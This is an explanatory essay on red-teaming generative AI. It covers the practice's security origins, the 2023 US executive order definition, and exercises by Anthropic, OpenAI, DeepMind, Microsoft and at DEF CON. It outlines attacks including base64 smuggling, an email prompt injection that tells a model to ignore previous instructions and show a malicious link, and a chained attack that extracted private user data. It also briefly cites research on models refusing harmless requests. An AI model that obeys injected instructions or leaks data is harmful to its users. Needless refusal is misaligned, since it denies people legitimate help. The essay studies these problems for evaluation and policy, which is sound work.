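# Red-teaming generative AI: can private industry testing take the place of public evaluation standards?

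## What is red-teaming of generative AI, and how does it differ from an audit?

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for harmful or unwanted behaviour in an AI system. One tester may try to coax a chatbot into giving a recipe for explosives. Another may send an email assistant a message with a hidden instruction to leak its owner's data. The companies that build generative AI do most of this testing themselves, under no common rules, and cite the results as evidence that their products are safe.

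A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video. Its developers train it on a very large body of existing material, and it then composes new material with similar patterns rather than following rules they wrote out. A programmer can test software that turns dates into weekdays by checking that it gives the right answer for every date in a century. A chatbot cannot be tested this way because users may type anything, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different ten-word inputs. Most requests also have no single right answer, and whether an answer does harm often depends on who reads it and why.

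The list of possible failures also grows as models improve, because new capabilities can create new weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's red team, gives the example of base64, a way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits. A large model can often read base64, so a malicious user may be able to use it to smuggle a forbidden request past the model. A small model may not understand the encoding, in which case the attack fails. Developers try to contain such problems with safeguards, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. Much red-teaming consists of attempts to get around these safeguards, and testers call a prompt that succeeds a jailbreak.

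### From war games to computer security

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier historians of red-teaming in tracing the practice back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Military usage later became very broad. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates as red teams too, reasoning that they also challenge an organisation's norms.

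Computer security adopted the narrower sense of red-teaming, in which someone plays the enemy. In 1996 Michael Skroch started a red team for information systems at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself*, the team's targets included two very large corporations and several government agencies, and its leader, Ruth Duggan, reported that the team had found specific weaknesses in every system.

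Sandia National Laboratories' *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes how the team's assessors study a system and its architecture and identify what they call "nightmare consequences". They profile the most likely attackers by knowledge, access, money, goals and tolerance for risk. Then they look for weaknesses that would let such an attacker cause one of those consequences, and rank the fixes. The profiles amount to a threat model, meaning a statement of who might cause or suffer harm, by what means and with what resources. Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007) ask the same question, "Secure from whom?", in *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a Sandia course.

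Red-teaming is most often confused with penetration testing. A penetration tester tries to break into a particular system, with permission, and reports whether it worked and how. A red team starts from the adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use, which may include weaknesses in parts of the system that haven't been built yet. Sandia National Laboratories' *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for prospective clients, recommends a penetration test to owners who want to know whether and how someone can breach their security, and a red team to those who face capable, adaptive adversaries and have a custom or critical system to protect.

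The boundary was never firm, though. Robbins and colleagues, at the same laboratory, list both penetration testing and benchmarking among eight types of red-teaming. According to the fact sheet, the assessment trade has "no common lexicon" and few common standards. Security specialists had not agreed on what red-teaming meant when AI companies adopted the term.

### The definition of October 2023

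The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming is in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. According to the order, the testing is most often done by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods, and the flaws they look for range from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse.

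The executive order's definition requires only that testing be structured and aim to find flaws. The controlled environment, the developers' help and the adversarial methods are all optional. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that this is broader than the usual security meaning, because it covers more than security and doesn't require an attack. Practice has also broadened. Microsoft's red team, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, plays both attackers and ordinary users who cause failures by accident.

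The order is also unclear about what to test. Its definition of red-teaming refers to an AI *system*, meaning any software, hardware or application that runs wholly or partly on AI. Yet the duty to report results applied to a type of AI *model*, which the order treats as a component. This type was the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to, for example, national security or public health. Developers of these models had to give the federal government the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, which had 270 days to write it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of "any" red-team testing they had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. On that wording, a company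 that had run no such tests had no results to report. The clause required developers to report to the government but not to publish the results.

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University note that the definition leaves open which flaws red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, and whether red-teaming is enough by itself. The definition also contains no pass mark, so it gives no way to tell a good result from a bad one. The researchers also surveyed published exercises, proposed a "question bank" for future ones, and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", an appearance of safety without a matching reduction in risk.

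The definition no longer has legal force because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His later order on testing new models relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But the questions Feffer and colleagues raised still apply to any company that announces it has red-teamed a model.

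### A model or a whole product

Confusing a model with a system matters in practice because the two can fail in different ways. The artifact, meaning the exact thing under test, may be a bare model or a system, which is a product that combines a model with filters, tools, data sources and an interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this distinction to sort the more than 100 products their team has tested since 2021.

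They illustrate the difference with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and show a malicious link. The assistant passes the message to the model to summarise. Language models often fail to distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only process, so the model may follow the hidden instruction and show the user a link that seems to come from a trusted tool. Because the attack arrives through the user's inbox, a tester with only the bare model could imitate parts of it but could not see its effect in the product.

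In one real operation, the Microsoft team chained several such steps. The testers used prompts in a language scarce in training data to find the names of a product's internal functions, planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data.

Testing only the model can also mislead in the other direction, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, for instance if a filter blocks it. The same model can also help a novelist with a draft or summarise patient records in a hospital, where a mistake would be far more serious. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop at which industry panellists leaned towards testing whole systems in addition to individual models. A company's claim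 that it "red-teamed" its AI therefore means little unless it states which version it tested and which safeguards were switched on.

### Red-teaming, benchmark and audit

Developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored by a fixed rule and run the same way on every model. This allows comparison between models, but it limits a benchmark to harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this limit as their main reason for distinguishing red-teaming from benchmarking. To explore whether a new model could talk people into risky behaviour, they wrote a prompt that got it to accept a scammer's goal, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to build a system that could run a phone-style scam automatically. Such work can show what later benchmarks should measure.

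Red teams produce numbers that look like benchmark scores. The usual one is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, for which the system produced the unwanted behaviour, as judged by a scoring rule. The rate can vary greatly depending on whether attempts or goals are counted. If testers pursue ten forbidden goals, try each one a hundred times and succeed once on each, the rate is 1 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by goals.

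An audit, by contrast, is an independent check of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion others can rely on.

| | Red-teaming | Benchmark | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find failures, including ones nobody has listed | To measure a known behaviour and compare models | To check claims or practices against stated criteria |
| Method | Testers play an adversary and change tactics as they learn | Every model gets the same items and the same scoring rule | An examiner gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria |
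| Who does it | Mostly the developer or people it hires | Anyone who has the items and access to the model | Someone independent of the party under examination |
| What a reader may conclude | The reported failures can occur in this artifact under these conditions; others may exist | The model got this score on these items | The party met the criteria or did not, as far as the evidence reached |

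Security specialists distinguished red-teaming from auditing long before generative AI. Wood and Duggan of Sandia insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit" in *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), a paper about their team's work on five projects. According to Feffer and colleagues, their reason was that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

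Sandia's own method shows why that would weaken an assessment. The system's staff give the assessors documentation and join in discussions, so that the team can find as many attack paths as possible in the time it has. An engineer who sees the assessors as colleagues will mention a component that worries her, but if she expects them to judge her department, she has a reason to keep quiet, and the team may never examine that component.

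This argument is a good reason to keep the conversations between a red team and the engineers private. But a company that claims this privacy cannot also present the exercise as an audit, because the participants spoke candidly on the understanding that nobody was there to pass judgement for the benefit of outsiders.

### Who tests, and what they can see

The weight a result deserves also depends on the tester's relation to the company. Microsoft's red team does first-party evaluation, or testing by the developer, when it tests Microsoft's products, even though separate product teams are responsible for the fixes. Robbins and colleagues gave programme managers several reasons to prefer a red team from outside the development group, including "You Find What You Look For" and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly".

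Second-party evaluation is testing by someone the developer contracts. It brings in an outside perspective, but the developer still chooses and pays the testers. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories working towards human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Commissioning a team means hiring it, so this support does not extend to third-party evaluation, which is testing by someone independent of the developer.

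Independent testers often have only black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its internals, its training records or the company's documents. The Carnegie Mellon University workshop summary notes that some have argued this is too little for a rigorous evaluation. Everyone else depends largely on the system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. The developer's own employees write the card and decide what goes in it.

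A company may therefore test its system skillfully, fix the problems it finds, and still leave the public with little more than its word. The alternative is a public evaluation standard, which is a published rule on how to test a system, what to report, or what result is acceptable. Whether private testing can replace such standards depends on whether it makes AI systems safer and, separately, on whether it gives people outside the company good reason to believe that it does.

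## How is a red-team exercise carried out, and how does the choice of testers affect what is found?

The organisers of a red-team exercise make many of their most important decisions before testing begins. They choose what to test, which harms to look for, who will do the testing, and what the testers may see and do. Each choice makes some failures easier to find and others harder.

AI developers rely mainly on three kinds of tester: crowdworkers, who earn a small fee per task; experts in fields such as chemistry or law; and computer programs. Developers published detailed accounts of exercises with all three in 2022 and 2023. The models tested are long out of date, but the accounts show how strongly the results depended on the type of tester.

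### The steps of an exercise

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how it organises their work in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The organisers have to choose which version of a model or system to test. If the model is still in development, they have to decide at what stage to test it, and every stage has a drawback.

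| Version under test | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, in time to influence its training | It is hard to use, may not show its full abilities, and differs from the product users will get |
| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals hold | It still differs from the product in safety |
| Pre-release model with model and system safeguards | Whether some filters and other system-level safeguards hold | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that start at release |
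| Released product | How the complete set of safeguards performs | Users already have it |

The next step is to build a threat model. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team first decides what damage would matter and then looks for ways somebody could cause it, because the team finds this more likely to turn up real risks than starting from a list of attacks. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI employees usually set the first priorities, since they know the early test results and have expectations about the model's abilities. Outside testers can narrow or widen the list later, but they start from the developer's priorities.

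A developer's priorities affect whom it recruits as testers. OpenAI prioritized areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and biased depictions for the image generator DALL-E 3. Experienced testers may be scarcer for some kinds of model than for others. Of the 15 people in or close to red-teaming who were interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 12 worked mainly on text models, while only two had tested video and two audio. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but it suggests that red-teaming has concentrated on text models.

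The testers also need access to the model. A programming interface lets them send prompts automatically and in bulk. The consumer product shows them what users will see. A data-labelling platform can display several answers side by side, but it steers testers toward specific tasks and gives them less freedom to explore.

Testers then receive instructions, which may describe the model, its safeguards and the harms of interest. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Some set out detailed categories of harm, while others never explained what would count as harmful.

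To see whether such differences matter, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An attacking program generated 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran them all against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker and its method stayed the same throughout, yet success rates changed with the wording. Very broad and very specific instructions both had higher success rates than those in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer.

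The finding about level of detail is better supported than the one about examples and definitions, because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways. The attacker was also a program, and people might respond differently. Still, the instructions can change the success rate, so a developer that reports the rate without them leaves out relevant information.

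During the test, OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating. Somebody must then decide which answers count as failures. A single failure doesn't show how often the model fails, since it may answer the same prompt differently next time. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts about, for example, a secretary and a boss. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

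Finally, the testers report their findings. OpenAI's staff compare these with the company's written policies and, where no policy applies, decide whether to write one. They also turn some findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, they took prompts from human testers, used GPT-4 to generate many similar ones, and built an automatic check of whether the system refused each prompt or rewrote it safely.

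Developers use other findings to train the model further. Microsoft's red team spent two weeks testing the company's Phi-4 language model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the developers addressed several risky behaviours with more safety training. Because a fix can create new problems, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair.

### Crowdworkers at Anthropic

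For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Their task was to "make the AI behave badly" by talking to it, typically for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

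The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. Anthropic, the company that ran the study, had built models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training), and four types:

- a plain language model, with almost no safety measures;
- a model with a long prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
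- a model that wrote sixteen answers and offered only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling;
- a model trained to produce answers that this scorer rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The scorer was a language model that Anthropic had trained on the workers' choices between pairs of answers, so the exercise supplied training data as well as test results. Nearly half of the 38,961 attacks went to the largest prompted model because Anthropic wanted to use the workers' choices from those attacks to train the scorer.

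By the automatic score, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because they gave evasive answers. The long prompt made little difference, which surprised the researchers because it had done well in their earlier tests with fixed questions. They suggested that the fixed questions may have been less adversarial than testers who could adapt during a conversation.

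The evidence that these models became safer with size is weaker than it looks. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The improvement appeared in the automatic score, which Anthropic had trained those models to do well on. The larger models may have become safer or just better at getting a good score, and the human ratings give little help in deciding which.

People rating those conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured how much they and the original attackers agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

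The crowdworkers also favoured harms that were easy to write prompts for. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks. Some reused a template asking for insults, changing a word or two each time, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics in the reviewed sample. Yet attempts to obtain offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence, so the topics workers chose most often were a poor indication of where the models were weakest.

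The workers left other weaknesses untested. Although the models were trained partly on computer code, the researchers saw no attempts to make them write malicious programs. Some workers did ask for dangerous technical instructions, but nobody knew whether they had the expertise to judge if the answers would work. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found successful types of role-play attack that were missing from the released data.

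Outsiders can study many of these faults because Anthropic published the attacks along with its instructions and methods. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong reasons not to publish such material, since it is offensive and may embarrass them, and acknowledged that others could use the data to train a more harmful model.

### Experts and GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting people who could judge the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers could not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 experts took part before the model's release in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The testing lasted six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

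OpenAI ran the tests in rounds. It began with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had experts test the model in those areas, added safeguards, and tested again. The experts started with an early version that had learned to follow instructions, rather than the raw model from the first stage of training, which they found too hard to use effectively. Later they tested versions with safeguards still in development.

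One of the testers was Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. He told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4, together with outside sources such as scientific papers, to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. A crowdworker could have typed the same request, but judging whether the answer was dangerous required a chemist. Ahmad and colleagues report that the testers also found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which OpenAI then tested further.

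The early version also gave more help than OpenAI wanted with planning attacks and finding websites that sold illegal goods. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards made the released version significantly safer, though many risks remained. However, the experts mostly saw an earlier version than the one released. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to March 10, 2023, within days of release.

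OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen testers with experience in risks it already knew about. Most were highly educated or came from industry, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI warned that this probably skewed the testing towards dangers that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Such a team is well suited to examining advice on toxins, but it is less likely to notice a slur or political rumour that only matters in a country none of its members know.

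OpenAI said it picked the examples in the GPT-4 system card to illustrate particular problems. They show that GPT-4 could fail in these ways, but a reader can't tell from them how often it did.

### Programs that test programs

Experts are expensive, and crowdworkers can get through only so many conversations in a day. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to remove this limit by using a language model to test a chatbot. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote the questions and also powered the chatbot that answered them. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, marked the offensive answers.

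In the simplest version, the researchers asked the program only for questions that one might put to another person. It wrote half a million, and the chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent. About 2.3 per cent of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36 per cent in an earlier collection by paid human testers. The human testers had set out to provoke offensive replies, while the program's questions showed that the chatbot could respond abusively to a fairly ordinary question.

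It also found problems that the human testers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in offensive answers, 37 did not occur anywhere in the human collection. The large number of questions also exposed harms that are hard to see in a single conversation. When the program asked similar questions about thousands of groups of people, the chatbot was much ruder about some groups than others. It was ruder about white men than about Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attributed to the wording of the chatbot's own prompt.

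Perez and colleagues then rewarded the question-writing model for getting offensive answers. The share of offensive answers rose to more than 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", most of them variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The program had mostly found the same failure repeatedly, much as some of Anthropic's workers had kept reusing a template. A reader who saw only the success rates would wrongly think that the second test had been ten times as productive. The researchers could adjust the training to get more variety, but this lowered the success rate.

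This kind of program also depends on people to define what it looks for. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations that humans had labelled, and they wrote separate rules to detect phone numbers, email addresses and copied training data. With these they found 1,709 answers that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, as well as real helpline numbers that the chatbot had given out in the wrong context. However many questions the program asks, it will miss any harm that nobody has thought of and written a detector for. Perez and colleagues therefore called their method a complement to manual testing.

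### The public event at DEF CON

In August 2023, a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, opened red-teaming to the public. Mislove (2023), in the White House post *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public red-teaming event for large language models. The organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 students from 18 states, and the organisers counted 17,469 conversations in their *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

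According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes each. The average participant held about eight conversations, so most people probably attempted only some of the tasks. The winners' prize was a graphics card. A contest on these terms favours attacks that work quickly and is a poor way to find failures that develop over a long conversation or take a day of reading to recognise.

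Quick attacks did work. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes how one contestant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Others tried to draw out false claims, racial stereotypes and breaches of privacy. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, judged that the event exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market.

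Employees of Cohere and Google, whose models had been tested, co-wrote the organisers' later report. The organisers showed it to their government, corporate and civil-society partners before publication. The authors said their analysis was independent, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

In a follow-up challenge, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers asked for flaws missing from the model card, a short public description of what a model should and shouldn't do. This task was closer to an audit than the earlier search for one-off jailbreaks, because participants had to compare the model with a published claim.

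### Microsoft's case for whole products and human judgement

All these exercises tested chatbots, mostly through conversation. In one of the more than 80 operations that Bullwinkel and colleagues had carried out by October 2024, they examined an application that used AI to process video. They found that it relied on an outdated piece of ordinary video software, which could let an attacker upload a malicious file and possibly reach Microsoft's internal resources. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. A team that only talked to the model would not have found this weakness, however expert it was in AI.

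Testers have found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually require full access to a model's internals. Real attackers tend to choose the simple ones. A team of machine-learning researchers may therefore spend its time on sophisticated attacks that few criminals would use.

Microsoft's team relies heavily on automation. It built and published PyRIT, a tool that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think automation can replace people. They report that language models are good enough at spotting hate speech but less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. People are also needed to decide what counts as harmful in another culture. When the team tested a family of Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well, even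 though their later training was only in English. The team left open whether refusals would also hold up in languages with less training data.

Their strongest example concerns people in distress. The testers held long conversations in which they played, for instance, someone who had lost a relative or spoke of self-harm. No attacker is involved, and a reply may do harm without breaking any obvious rule. Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging such replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when given to an innocent user than to someone who worked hard to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

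Human testers may read a great deal of disturbing material, and both Microsoft and OpenAI recommend mental-health support for them.

### Practice in 2026

Developers now combine the different kinds of tester. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes jailbreak testing by the company's own staff and by outsiders. OpenAI also reran attacks from earlier tests to make sure they no longer worked, and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

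Anthropic's practice is similarly mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes new, harder tests of safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic had both employees and outsiders attack the safeguards against misuse in hacking (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5*).

Automated testing programs have changed the most since 2022. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had. OpenAI reported this result about its own system, and it covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. For attacks of this kind, the result undercuts any argument for human testers based on their skill at attack.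 It affects Microsoft's argument about judgement less, because a program that is good at breaking into a system may still be bad at recognising which outcomes matter.

OpenAI uses the new attacker both to train its models and to measure their progress. This raises the same problem as Anthropic's scorer in 2022, because a model may learn to resist the tester it trained against without becoming equally resistant to others. OpenAI tries to guard against this by also testing on kinds of attack not used in training. But because the attacker is rewarded for making attacks succeed, its training does not lead it to search for cases where a user gets a harmful answer without attacking the model.

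## What did the Carnegie Mellon study of published red-teaming conclude?

People outside a company can learn about its red-teaming only from published accounts. Feffer and colleagues compared these accounts to see whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough for governments to base rules on it. They concluded that it was still too vague, and that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theater. However, their sample was small and limited to what companies had chosen to disclose, and they acknowledged that private testing may work well.

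### Six exercises, 104 papers and the NIST comments

The researchers found six cases by searching for reports and news stories about recent exercises. Four appeared in the previous section: OpenAI's work with experts on GPT-4, DeepMind's automated test of a chatbot built on Gopher, Anthropic's exercise with crowdworkers, and the DEF CON contest. The other two were Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, and Anthropic's tests of Claude 2 for risks to national security. For each case, the researchers looked at what the testers were trying to find, which version they tested, who they were, what resources they had, what the organisers published, and what anyone did about the results.

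They also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. They analysed the comments NIST received after it asked the public in December 2023 for advice on carrying out Biden's executive order, and discussed the same issues with experts from industry, government and universities at the Carnegie Mellon workshop.

The sample has only six cases, and two of them, the Gopher and crowdworker exercises, were research projects that the companies wrote up as scientific papers. Such papers usually describe their methods in some detail, so the sample may make companies look more open than they are when they launch an ordinary product.

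### What the companies disclosed

The exercises called red-teaming had little in common. Four had a single round of testing, while Microsoft and OpenAI used early results to decide what to test next. Some testers had a specific target, such as dangers to national security, but more often they looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers hoped that a broad brief would lead testers to explore many kinds of failure, but this didn't always work. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, produced repetitive attacks.

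Examples of harmful output were public in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all of its crowdworkers' attacks, while OpenAI and DeepMind released a selection. In other cases, the organisers considered the details too sensitive to share. The three cases with public examples include both research projects, so GPT-4 is the only case in which a company published examples from testing a product it was about to launch.

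None of the six accounts gave the full cost of the red-teaming. At most, they included what crowdworkers earned. Feffer and colleagues thought this omission hard to justify, because a budget helps an attacker much less than a list of successful attacks does. Without the figures, an independent group can't tell whether it could afford a similar exercise or whether only the companies could.

Accounts of what happened after the testing were also patchy. Anthropic had tested some of its remedies and reported that they made attacks harder. Other remedies were only proposed, such as training a model to assign a low probability to the bad answers the testers had found, which nobody had tried in that setting.

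The researchers did not find that red-teaming had led a company to withhold a model in any of the six cases. They suggested this is to be expected because a company's own testers have a conflict of interest and will probably never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers may recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it.

The explanation is plausible, but the six cases are weak evidence for it. News stories and company reports about red-teaming tend to appear when a company launches a product. A company that abandoned a model after a bad test would have had less reason to announce the test, so the researchers would have been less likely to find it. At DEF CON, contestants attacked models that were already on the market. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how often testing stopped a release in 2023, and a worse one to how often it does so in 2026.

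One result in favour of red-teaming is that the testers in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. All the models had also been through other evaluations, so this is some evidence that red-teaming adds something to those.

### Harms people agree on and harms they don't

For their survey of research, Feffer and colleagues searched academic databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", and sorted the papers in two ways, one of which was by method of attack. In what they call brute force, people write prompts and judge the answers by hand. Other researchers add AI to this process, usually to write the prompts or spot the failures. In an algorithmic search, a program keeps altering a prompt until the prompt gets past a safeguard. A targeted attack exploits a particular part of the system, such as its training data or its poor performance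 in a rare language.

They also sorted the papers by whether the risks were "dissentive", meaning people disagree about whether an output is harmful, or "consentive", meaning they agree. Dissentive risks include hate speech, bloody images and answers to questions about building a bomb. Consentive risks include leaks of private information or training data, insecure computer code, and material for phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money.

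| Type of risk | Brute force | Brute force with AI | Algorithmic search | Targeted attack | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive only | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 | 69 |
| Consentive only | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All papers | 20 | 42 | 14 | 28 | 104 |

About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks (outputs that might be acceptable in some settings), and fewer than a fifth dealt only with consentive risks (outputs that are acceptable in none). Feffer and colleagues thought this was the wrong balance because it took attention away from consentive risks and could make models overcautious. They cite Röttger and colleagues, who found models refusing harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke.

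The distinction is hard to maintain, though. In an earlier version of the study, the two categories were "subjective" and "objective" risk, distinguished by whether one needs context to judge the harm. In a blog post titled *Research paper*, a member of an engineering group at the Digital Harbor Foundation rightly objects that all the examples of objective risk seem to need context too. A company may want a fake phishing message to train its staff, and a computer security teacher may want insecure code for students to repair. An assistant that reads out a phone number may be leaking a secret or helping the owner of the address book.

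The new names help a little, because researchers can measure agreement by showing the same outputs to many people and seeing how often their judgements match. But Feffer and colleagues instead sorted the papers by the risk that each stated or implied. Some of their placements would probably surprise the public, since it is far from obvious that people disagree more about instructions for a bomb than about a phishing email.

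The choice of search terms may also have produced some of the imbalance. Many of the refusals that jailbreaks try to overcome concern violence, sex or hate. Researchers who study leaks of training data or insecure code may describe their work as privacy or software security and never use the word "jailbreak", so a search for it will tend to miss them. The 69 papers are good evidence about research called red-teaming or jailbreaking, but weaker evidence about how much work the whole field devotes to each kind of harm.

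Much red-teaming depends on somebody's judgement of what is acceptable, and Feffer and colleagues ask whose values the testers are applying. One benchmark in their survey measures agreement with Chinese values, while other researchers warn that many evaluations reflect English-speaking or Western values. The rate at which testers elicit "harmful" answers is hard to interpret unless they explain what they counted as harmful.

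### The argument for "security theater"

The study's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Companies and researchers use the word "red-teaming" for very different activities, so the word alone tells a reader little.
- No common standard lays down what a report on red-teaming should contain, and many reports leave out important details.
- It is often unclear what developers did about the failures that testers found.
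- Therefore, to invoke red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on security theater.

The premise that practice varies has the best support, because the companies largely accepted it. In its comments to NIST, Google complained that the term "red-teaming" was "often used as a catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large US companies, asked for common definitions and global standards. Even companies with experience of red-teaming wanted concrete guidance. These comments carry particular weight because the companies know what they do in private, whereas the researchers had to rely on what was public. A 2026 review by Feffer, Qian and colleagues of red-teaming instructions showed that practice still varied.

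The commenters also disagreed widely on remedies. Google wanted outside red-teaming to be required or recommended only "where necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining how to judge feasibility. Intel preferred to start with technical specialists and add other experts as needed. Mozilla wanted independent testing, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety wanted testers who resembled a product's expected users. They could all support red-teaming while disagreeing about who should do it because the term is vaguely defined.

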